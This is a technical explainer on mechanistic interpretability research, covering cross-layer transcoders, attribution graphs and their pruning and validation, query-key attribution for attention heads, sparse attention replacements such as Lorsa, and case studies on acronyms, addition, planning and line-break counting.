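If the MLPs at layers 4 to 9 all add to the direction for French legal text, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent this with one latent instead of six. That latent reads the residual stream at layer 4 and has its own output vector for each of the six layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs at Anthropic and used them to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a single prompt leads to a single next token.

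In many models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, the residual stream's vectors grow longer with depth, and each layer rescales the stream before reading it. A feature that stays at its original size therefore shrinks relative to everything else, so layers have to repeat one another to keep amplifying the features that later layers use.

### Architecture and loss

Let $x^\ell$ be the vector entering the MLP at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the MLP's output. The CLT computes latents at every layer and reconstructs each output from the latents of that layer and all earlier ones:

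$$z^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\, z^k$$

Training covers all layers at once and minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\|w_i^\ell\|\, z_i^\ell\right)$$

Here $w_i^\ell$ is the concatenation of all of latent $i$'s decoder vectors, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If $c\,\|w_i^\ell\|$ is 1, an activation of 3 adds $0.995\lambda$ to the loss and an activation of 6 adds almost exactly $\lambda$, whereas an L1 penalty would double. Because the penalty is nearly constant for strong activations, it shrinks them much less than L1 does.

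This design makes CLTs large. A latent at the first layer of an $L$-layer model has $L$ decoder vectors and one at the last layer has one, so the average is about $L/2$. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on one H100 data-centre graphics processor. They report that CLTs still match or beat per-layer transcoders trained with the same amount of compute, because a CLT needs far fewer latents in total.

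Their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents and left 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained with an L0 of 88. L0 here counts the active latents per token across all layers, so 88 is only about five per layer. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents and left 21.7% unexplained, even with an L0 of 235.

### From the replacement model to the local replacement model

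Replacing every MLP's output with the CLT's reconstruction gives a replacement model, in which attention runs as usual. An error at one layer changes the next layer's input, so the CLT has to encode vectors unlike those it was trained on, and errors build up.

With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues selected prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This filter removes trivial tokens, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. But a replacement model that disagrees with the original on half of nontrivial tokens can't substitute for it.

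They therefore build a second version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, the factors it uses to rescale the stream, and every MLP output.
2. Hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at the recorded values.
3. At each layer and token position, add the error $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$ to the CLT's reconstruction.

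On this prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original. This would be true with any dictionary, however poor, because the error terms make up for whatever the latents miss. With no latents at all, the errors would supply every MLP output. Evidence for the dictionary has to come from how much of the computation runs through latents and from how similarly the two models respond to changes. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere.

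### Nodes and edges

The only nonlinearities left in the local replacement model are the latents' activation functions. An attribution graph records the linear effects between its nodes, which are the token embeddings, the active latents at each position, an error node for each layer and position, and the most likely next tokens. Embeddings and error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches an error node ends there.

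The edge from a latent $s$ to a later latent $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t \cdot J_\ell\, d_s^{\ell}$$

where $z_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s^{\ell}$ is its decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder row of $t$. The Jacobian $J_\ell$, a matrix of derivatives, carries a change in the stream at the position of $s$ to the point where $t$ reads. It adds up every route that avoids the MLPs, whether along the residual stream or through attention heads.

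For example, suppose $s$ reads at layer 4 with an activation of 2, $t$ reads at layer 7 in the same position, and no attention head connects them. If the decoder vectors of $s$ for layers 4, 5 and 6 have dot products of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 with $e_t$, the edge weight is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. The vectors for layer 7 and later do not count because they are added to the stream after $t$ reads it.

In the local replacement model, the incoming edges of a latent sum exactly to its pre-activation, and one backward pass gives all the edges into a node.

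### Pruning by influence

A short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues replace each weight by its absolute value and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. If $\hat{A}$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

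If an output token has two incoming edges, 3 from a latent and −1 from an error node, dividing their absolute values by the total gives 0.75 and 0.25. The latent in turn receives 1.5 from a word in the prompt and 0.5 from another error node, which also become 0.75 and 0.25. The word's influence on the output is then $0.75 \times 0.75 \approx 0.56$, and the error nodes account for the other 0.44.

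The same numbers give the two usual scores for a graph. The replacement score, 0.56 here, is the share of influence on the output that starts from the prompt's words and passes only through latents. The completeness score, 0.75 here, is the share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by their influence. A long path can have a low replacement score even when each of its steps is fairly complete.

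By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of 500. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses similar cut-offs of 80% and 95%, after first limiting the graph to its 4,096 most influential latents. For a prompt about the acronym of a fictional security group, the choice of threshold has these effects:

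| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The method takes absolute values, so a latent that suppresses the output counts as much as one that promotes it. The influence score measures the size of a node's effect, and the signed edges give its direction.

### From "Digital Analytics Group" to "DAG"

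The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", a single token in its vocabulary. The group is fictional, so the model has to form the acronym from the words.

The graph starts from latents that are active on "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Attention heads carry their output to the last position, where it activates latents that promote tokens with a particular letter in a particular place, such as a D at the start or an A in the middle. These feed latents for "DA" followed by another letter and latents for "DAG", which raise the score of the output token "DAG". Each of the three words also has a direct edge to the output through attention heads alone. Other latents indicate that the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym begins with N. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it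 mainly affects the model's attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

This account describes groups of latents. Three latents are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or capitalisations. The researchers merged them into one "supernode" because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt and all three have positive edges to the same later latents.

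The researchers tested this account by changing the original model. They set every latent in a group to the negative of its original value, kept the attention weights fixed, and measured the other groups. Suppressing a word's latents weakened the latents for its letter, and suppressing the latents for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" group.

Some of this agreement is nearly automatic. The intervention changes the stream along a latent's decoder vectors, and the next latent reads that change with its encoder row, which is also how the edge weight was computed. Ameisen and colleagues point this out and say that the informative effects are those after the first link. These later effects were harder to produce. Reversing the group for an A in the middle barely changed the output, and an effect appeared only at five times that strength. Ameisen and colleagues also chose, for each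 group, the range of layers in which the intervention had the largest effect.

A test on another prompt is less likely to be passed by construction, because the prediction is that an intervention will not have a large effect. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph shows one path from "sport" to sports in general and another from Jordan's name to basketball. If the paths are separate, suppressing one should leave the other mostly intact. Suppressing either path changed the score for "basketball" substantially but affected the other path much less.

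### Addition on one prompt and on ten thousand

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. On one path in its attribution graph, latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which activates a latent for sums ending in 5. Other paths produce a sum of around 92 from the approximate size of the numbers. The two results together activate latents for a sum ending in 95.

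Suppressing the latents for the final 6 weakened the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then confidently output 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. The researchers warn against overinterpreting this result. Suppressing the final 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would have given 92.

The latent for "6 plus 9" is an entry in a lookup table, and some intermediate step of this kind is unavoidable. A latent's pre-activation is a sum of one term for each number plus a constant. Suppose a latent were active whenever two digits add up to 5, including 1+4 and 2+3. The pre-activations for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4, because they contain the same terms. At least one of 1+3 and 2+4 must therefore also exceed the threshold, even though their sums are 4 and 6. So a latent cannot in general detect a sum directly from the two numbers,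 and the same limit applies to an MLP's neurons. A layer of lookup latents solves the problem, although the model may solve it in another way.

Researchers can also study addition beyond a single prompt, because they can list every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each latent's activity on a grid. Within this domain, the plot completely describes what activates the latent. The researchers used these plots to find mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. For example, they had labeled the "6 plus 9" latent as a detector of sums ending in 5, because a 5 tended to come next in the passages that activated it.

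They then set the prompts aside and looked at the fixed part of each link, which for a CLT is

$$V_{st} = e_t \cdot \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell}$$

They kept only latents that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems. Most of the remaining links made sense. For instance, the latents for sums ending in 5 receive input from "6 plus 9", "7 plus 8" and other pairs whose sums end in 5. The fixed weights show how the entries in this addition table are connected, rather than just the one entry used in a single prompt.

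### Interference in the fixed weights

Outside such a narrow domain, the fixed weights are hard to interpret. For example, one latent promotes the names of games, but its largest weights connect it mostly to unrelated latents. The likely cause is interference, as with per-layer transcoders. A sizeable share of even the largest positive weights connected latents that were never active together in a sample of 150 million tokens.

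Ameisen and colleagues reduce the interference by weighting each link by how its two latents behave on real text:

$$V_{st}^{TWERA} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t\, z_s]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\, V_{st}$$

The fraction is the average activity of $s$, weighted toward tokens where $t$ is strongly active. Its product with $V_{st}$ is zero when $V_{st}$ is 0.9 but the two latents never occur together, and 0.5 when $V_{st}$ is 0.1 and the fraction is 5. Ordering connections by this product gave the games latent many more sensible connections.

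The correction can rank very small fixed weights near the top just because the latents often occur together. If one latent always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the corrected weight is zero however strong the suppression is. The formula also covers only links within one token position and leaves out everything that attention carries.

### How well the graphs predict the model

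Attribution graphs have shorter paths when they are built with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) than with per-layer transcoders. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from a word to the output has 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The per-layer graph contains a chain of seven latents that all represent Copenhagen, which the CLT merges into latents at layer 1. Merging a chain can hide steps that the model takes.

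Shorter paths also raise the replacement score. Ameisen and colleagues present two graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The CLT graph has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for the per-layer transcoder graph. The similar completeness scores mean that each node is about equally well explained in both graphs. A rough calculation suggests that path length accounts for most of the gap in replacement scores, since raising completeness to the power of path length gives about 0.60 for the CLT graph (0.80^2.3) and 0.40 for the per-layer graph (0.78^3.7). However, the path lengths come from the Copenhagen prompt.

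To test whether influence in the graph predicts effects in the original model, the researchers removed every latent in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much each later latent changed. The Spearman correlation between influence and these changes was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings agree exactly. Influence also predicted effects on the output better than a latent's activation or its direct edge to the output did. These results support using influence to choose which latents to examine. They don't test whether the graph predicts the sign of an effect, because both quantities are absolute values. The direct links that interventions almost have to confirm probably also contribute to the correlation.

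A stricter test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compare how the activations shift. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 40% of the size of the original model's shift. Agreement got much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the shift. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the replacement model's rescaling factors are fixed, whereas the original model can dampen a large change by rescaling the residual stream. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test than smaller ones, even though they reconstruct the activations better. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities, but their errors accumulated slightly faster.

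An attribution graph is therefore more trustworthy about neighbouring layers than about long chains. In the successful case studies, researchers intervened strongly on groups of latents and looked for changes in the expected direction. This is a much weaker test than predicting the size of each effect.

### What a graph leaves out

On some prompts, error nodes dominate the graph. One example is a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitalisation. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses, and its graph contains latents related to refusal. But almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node, so the graph can't show how the model recognised the request. Dictionary reconstructions are worst on unusual text like this, which is also where someone investigating an attack would most want an explanation.

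A graph contains only active latents, so it also omits latents that the model suppressed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for "can't answer" are active by default, and latents for familiar people and facts suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't show the "can't answer" latents, although the model answers partly because they are inactive. The researchers found them by pairing prompts about known and unknown names, such as Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", and examining the latents that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This works if someone already has a suitable contrast in mind. Otherwise, they would have to search tens of millions of inactive latents.

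Latents are often narrower than labels such as "say DAG" suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no latent was active on all twelve, as a general "say 'during'" latent would be. Latents also became less general as the CLT grew, so a larger dictionary lowers the reconstruction error but produces more fragmented latents.

Supernodes are a partial remedy that depends on a researcher's judgement of which latents play the same role on a given prompt. The team tried automatic clustering but found no method that produced all the groupings they needed. Different prompts may activate different latents from the same family, which makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism. The simplified diagrams also leave out parts of the pruned graph that the team considers necessary but uninteresting, and the team did not measure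 how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams explain. Lindsey and colleagues compare attribution graphs to execution traces, which record one run of a program without giving its general rule.

### Open tools and training choices

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make attribution graphs. The Circuit Tracer library supports per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, and users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia by the time of Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 overview. In Gemma 2 2B, a graph for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" shows one path from Dallas through "Texas" latents to "Austin" and another directly from Dallas to "Austin".

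For the greater-than task in GPT-2, a CLT from the company Goodfire has latents that promote suitable years, some of them only when the first year ends in a number close to 11. Another latent promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. These results differ somewhat from the earlier neuron-level account of the same behaviour.

Yang, Xiong and colleagues extended the method to images in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026), using per-layer transcoders on Gemma 3 4B, and Mazur and colleagues extended it to an image generator. Both show that the technique carries over. But Yang and colleagues intervened in a model whose MLPs they had already replaced with transcoders, and they judged the results by inspection, so their experiments provide more evidence about the replacement model than about the original.

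Lindsey and colleagues compared several designs on GPT-2. CLTs had better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically, meaning that more of the computation ran through latents. Skip transcoders, which had looked strong on prediction loss, reduced the reconstruction error without improving the replacement score, probably because the skip matrix passes on earlier layers' errors along with their latents. Training a set of skip transcoders to preserve the model's predictions lowered the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

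Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, also tried optimising the replacement score itself, but got unstable, noisy results. Their open library mainly reduces the resources needed for training. They used it to train a CLT with about a million latents on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, and they report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. Scores like these depend heavily on the choice of prompts, so they can't be used to rank dictionaries from different studies.

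*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) compares ways of enforcing sparsity on the same prompts. Its method pools the latents of all layers and keeps the 360 with the largest outputs on each token. An ordinary TopK rule gives ten latents to each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, although the middle layers are much harder to reconstruct than the first and last. Pooling gave layer 16 an average of 14.4 latents and layer 36 an average of 0.9. BatchTopK pools across a whole batch as well as across layers, and needs fixed thresholds when it is later applied to a single text.

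| Sparsity rule | Active latents | FVU (%) | Dead latents (%) | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2 | 41.2 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0 | – | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6 | 3.0 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1 | 3.2 | 0.617 | 0.902 |

TopK across layers has the best scores for both reconstruction and graphs. Its gain over TopK in each layer is modest, and reconstruction improved in 27 layers but worsened in the last nine. The comparison with JumpReLU is weaker than it seems, because that CLT used a different sparsity penalty from the one in *Circuit Tracing* and lost 41% of its latents during training, so better tuning might help it. Despite having the worst reconstruction, it came second on the replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active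 latents. TopK's fixed number of active latents also let them skip most of the decoder's arithmetic and train 2.9 times faster. Doubling the number of latents lowered the FVU by about 11%, and at that rate halving the FVU would take a dictionary more than sixty times as large.

### Planning across model sizes

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) compared five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to see whether they plan ahead. They used attribution graphs built from per-layer transcoders. By their definition, a model plans if an internal representation of a later word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words before it.

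In a simple case, the prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is", and the next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. The 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" in more than 80% of such cases, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". In the graphs, latents for "accountant" are active before the article appears and feed latents that promote "an".

Hanna and Ameisen then set these latents to zero, which made "an" less likely where the model had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had been wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often fail the task. The interventions had almost no effect where the answer was "a", the more common article and the models' default.

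The "accountant" direction influences the prediction of "an" largely through intermediate latents, as the graph indicated. The alternative is that it happens to overlap with the output direction for "an", in which case no planning is necessary. A list of active latents could not have ruled this out, but repeating the intervention with all other latents held fixed, so that only the direct effect on the output remained, produced much weaker effects.

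Longer plans were rare. In rhyming couplets, changing the rhyme latents at the end of the first line led the largest models to end the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to it did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach, so the models represented a rhyme in advance without adapting the rest of the line to it. In an earlier Anthropic study, Claude 3.5 Haiku had seemed to do both, with a latent for "rabbit" shaping the whole line before the word appeared. Hanna and Ameisen could not extend the comparison to other model families of similar ability because few open transcoders exist for large models.

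The couplet circuit also depends on a step the graphs don't explain. Near the end of the second line, the model attends to the end of the first, where the rhyme latents are active, and copies their information forward. The graph shows only the copying, so Hanna and Ameisen needed separate interventions to show that latents for "near the end of a line" cause the model to attend there.

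## Explaining attention patterns

Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they don't show why a head attended to one position rather than another. This left one step unexplained in the rhyming couplets. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where the omission makes the graphs "essentially useless".

### Two graphs that miss the main step

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, latents for "Sally" at the first mention have direct edges to the output and to latents that promote "Sally" at the last position. The graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the name occurred earlier, but it leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" that leads an attention head to "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards here, since Elhage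 and colleagues had already explained such heads, called induction heads, in small attention-only models.

A second prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers B. Its graph traces the answer to a latent for text that follows "(b)", but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The team then found three latents that respond to the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that the answer depends on them. They guessed that the query at the last position matches these latents and that heads then copy the letter B from there. They could not test this guess with the graph, because the match happens in the queries and keys.

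### An attention score as a sum over pairs

Before the softmax, a head's score for position $i$ attending to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j$$

up to a constant scaling factor. The score is linear in $x_i$ when $x_j$ is fixed, and linear in $x_j$ when $x_i$ is fixed, so it is a bilinear function of the two. If an SAE writes each vector as a sum of latents plus a bias and an error, multiplying out gives

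$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_c z_a^{(i)}\, z_c^{(j)} \left(d_a^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_c\right) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

where $a$ runs over the latents at the query position and $c$ over those at the key position. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, compute these terms, rank them by size and call the method query–key attribution. The factor in brackets depends only on the weights, like the fixed links between transcoder latents, but it multiplies two activations instead of one. A latent at the key position therefore affects the score only through whatever is present at the query position.

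One prompt changes the aunt's name to "Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two kinds of latent pairs interact strongly here. A "Mary" latent at the query position interacts with a "word after Mary" latent at the key position, and latents for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other.

| Query latent | Key latent: "word after Mary" at 1.5 | Key latent: "aunt or uncle's name" at 1 |
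|---|---|---|
| "Mary" at 2 | 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| "Aunt or uncle's name" at 1 | 1 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 | 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |

The score for "Sue" is the sum, 3.8. Kamath and colleagues also found that the mixed pairs contributed little, so at least two separate factors make the head attend to this word.

An attention weight depends on the scores at all positions, because the softmax normalizes across them. Suppose the only competing position is the first "Mary", which has the aunt or uncle latent at 1 but not the "word after Mary" latent. Its score is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, and "Sue" receives $e^{3.8}/(e^{3.8}+e^{1.1})$, or 94% of the attention. The 0.9 term is the same at both positions, so it cancels and does not affect the weights, although it is the second-largest term in the table. If the text contained another "Sue" with the same score, the weight on the first would fall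 to 48% even though its own terms had not changed. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms at every position, including negative terms, but they have to look for the important competing positions by hand.

The number of terms is also a problem. With 100 active latents at each position, plus a bias and an error, a single attention score has 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms. A prompt of 500 tokens has about 125,000 pairs of positions for each head. Ameisen and colleagues foresaw this "quadratic explosion" when they proposed the approach. In many models, the score also depends on the distance between the two positions, because the model rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text.

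### Connecting the scores to a graph

Query–key attribution explains one head at a time, so researchers also need to know which heads carried each edge. This is hard in a graph built from transcoders because an edge can span many layers. If two latents are four layers apart in a model with 16 heads per layer, and information can pass through one head or none at each layer, there are $17^4 = 83{,}521$ possible routes.

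Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge splits into a part that went through attention, a part that went through the MLP and a part that stayed in the stream. The attention part splits further into one contribution per head, which they call the head loadings. But the graphs lose the advantage of transcoders, which made edges through MLPs linear.

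For "Aunt Sally", a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the last position. Their attention scores came from latents for names in general and latents for names of aunts and uncles. Removing the aunt and uncle latents from the keys at "Sally" in 3 to 10% of the model's heads made the model predict common aunt names instead. When the attention of all other heads was held fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough, probably because later heads otherwise compensate for those that stop attending. An earlier group of heads had brought "Aunt" to the position of "Sally" by matching first names with the titles before them. These two steps give the explanation that the original graph lacked, but the researchers left out the effect of position, which would matter in a text with several aunts.

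The method explains the World War II question less completely. It shows how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but not how it came to mark that option. The heads that carry the letter B generally tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening the "correct answer" latents on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer, which supports the team's earlier guess. These latents seem to arise from a combination of "1945" and "end of World War II", but error nodes hide the inputs from other positions.

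### Attention heads that compare things

In these examples, queries and keys select a position and the values supply the content. The selection can also be the computation itself, as in a third prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Similar latents on "banana" feed the answer in both graphs, so the graphs don't explain why the "yellow" prompt leads to "plausible property" and the "red" prompt to "discordant statement".

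Kamath and colleagues found that different attention heads carry the edges. In one set, called concordance heads, the pair of banana and yellow raises the attention score, and banana and red lowers it. Discordance heads do the reverse. When concordance heads attend to "banana", they write a "correct" signal into the residual stream, while discordance heads write an "incorrect" signal. Replacing a single "yellow" latent with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The researchers found no clear evidence in either task that the model first works out the answer and then compares it with the one given.

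Holding attention fixed removes this comparison from the graph, because the comparison is the dot product between query and key. The edits to the queries provide good evidence for the mechanism on these prompts. It is still unclear how many kinds of fact the heads can check. Kamath and colleagues label a head by its role on the prompt being studied, and expect it to have other roles elsewhere. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a tool for examining a head's behaviour across the whole range of text.

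### Reducing the number of pairs

Several methods try to reduce the number of latent pairs that someone has to read. Kamath and colleagues describe earlier research that trained SAEs together with a mask over pairs of latents and penalised the mask for keeping many of them. *Progress on Attention*, an informal Anthropic report by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, proposes separate dictionaries for a head's queries and keys, in which query latent $i$ interacts only with key latent $i$. With 1,000 latents on each side, a head then has 1,000 possible interactions instead of a million. The researchers train the dictionaries to reproduce the head's attention pattern rather than its query and key vectors, so they need not represent differences between scores that the softmax makes irrelevant.

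Researchers have been trying both single directions and whole matrices to represent each query and key latent. The choice matters for an induction head, which attends to positions where the preceding word matches the current word, whatever that word is. With single directions, "Aunt" and "Uncle" each need their own pair of latents, while a matrix can compare many words in one interaction.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for low-dimensional subspaces in which queries and keys align to produce high attention scores. In language models, the method found such subspaces for semantic categories and for binding, the tracking of which items in a text belong together. The paper also reports how much of each score the subspaces leave unexplained, so readers can tell when a plausible query-key match is only a partial explanation.

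A more drastic option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to far fewer positions. Accounting for 90% of the attribution then took 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original. The retrained model's circuits are easier to read, but the original GPT-2 may do the same tasks differently.

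### Replacing whole attention layers

Studying attention heads one at a time can mislead if a single function is spread over several heads that each also do other things. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with the superposition of features in neurons. Jermyn and colleagues tested for it with multitoken transcoders, dictionaries that predict an attention layer's output over a whole text. Each latent moves information using its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. When every latent was restricted to one head, two to four times as many had to be active to reach the same reconstruction error. The restricted latents also attended between seemingly unrelated words more often. Jermyn and colleagues consider these results moderate evidence for attention superposition.

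Multitoken transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model, so they can't explain those patterns. SAEs trained on the output of an attention layer can't either. Jermyn and colleagues first tried a more ambitious replacement layer, with many simple heads that compute their own patterns. Some of these heads had recognisable functions, including induction, but the team ran into training problems it could not solve.

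He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a layer of this kind, which they call Lorsa. Each unit reads one direction at earlier positions and writes one direction at the current one:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = z_i\, w_o$$

Only the units with the largest values of $z_i$ contribute at each position. The training loss is the error in predicting the original layer's output.

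| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa units per layer | Active units per token | Separate attention patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6,000 | 64 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32,000 | 128 | 256 |

Groups of units share query and key matrices, which limits the replacement layer to about eight times the parameters of the original. He et al. also wanted one-dimensional queries and keys, but the error rose noticeably when they reduced these dimensions, so computing where to attend seems to require more than one direction.

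About a quarter of the units Lorsa learned were spread over several original attention heads. One performs induction only for the word "you", and two heads in layer 5 of Pythia-160M contribute to it almost equally. In Llama 3.1 8B, three units move information about the first number in "36+62=" to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Across 24 comparisons on Pythia-160M, Lorsa's automated interpretability scores were higher than those of SAEs in 6, lower in 3 and tied in 15.

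These scores measure how readable the units are. Since the loss covers only the layer's output, a replacement could produce the right output through attention patterns that the model doesn't use. He et al. report that Lorsa's query and key matrices do not simply copy the original ones. This difference may be how Lorsa separates functions that share a head, but it also means that an explanation of Lorsa's attention needs testing in the original model.

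A group at Fudan University has since combined Lorsa with transcoders, replacing both attention and the MLP in every layer with sparse units. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers circuit graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B and lists the query and key latents that contribute most to where each attention unit attends. Other open tools do not do this yet. For example, Draye and colleagues still freeze attention in CLT-Forge and name attention attribution as a next step.

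### Counting characters to break a line

All these methods assume that a list of latents, or of pairs of latents, describes what a head does well. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where such a list hides a simple calculation. Many documents break each line before it exceeds a fixed number of characters. To predict these breaks, a model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and decide whether the next word fits. The model receives only tokens, without their lengths in characters.

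In the paper's main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters including a space and a full stop. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly predicts a line break. The attribution graph contains latents for the position in the line, the width of the previous line, the distance from the limit and the planned word.

Ten latents represent the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and usually two are active at once. Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the residual stream for every count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a smooth, winding curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The ten latents mark points along this curve, and combinations of neighbouring latents approximate the stretches between them. Removing the six dimensions mainly harmed line-break prediction.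 Replacing the part of the activation that represents the count with the average for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break, so the model uses this representation.

### Comparing two counts with a rotation

The curve helps a head compare the count $i$ with the line width $k$. If the model stored each as a length along one direction, the attention score would be proportional to $i \times k$. A count of 45 in a 50-character line would give 2,250, and a count of 60 in an 80-character line would give 4,800, even though the first line has only 5 characters left and the second has 20. Rescaling the two numbers would not fix this.

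On a circle the comparison is easy. Let each character correspond to 2 degrees, so that the count is at angle $2i$ and the width at $2k$. If the head's matrices rotate the count forward by another 10 degrees, the score becomes

$$\cos(2(k - i) - 10)$$

with the angle in degrees. It is highest when five characters remain, whatever the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real, more complicated curves. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one such head's query and key matrices, the similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. The head then attends to the previous line break, which signals that the end of the line is near.

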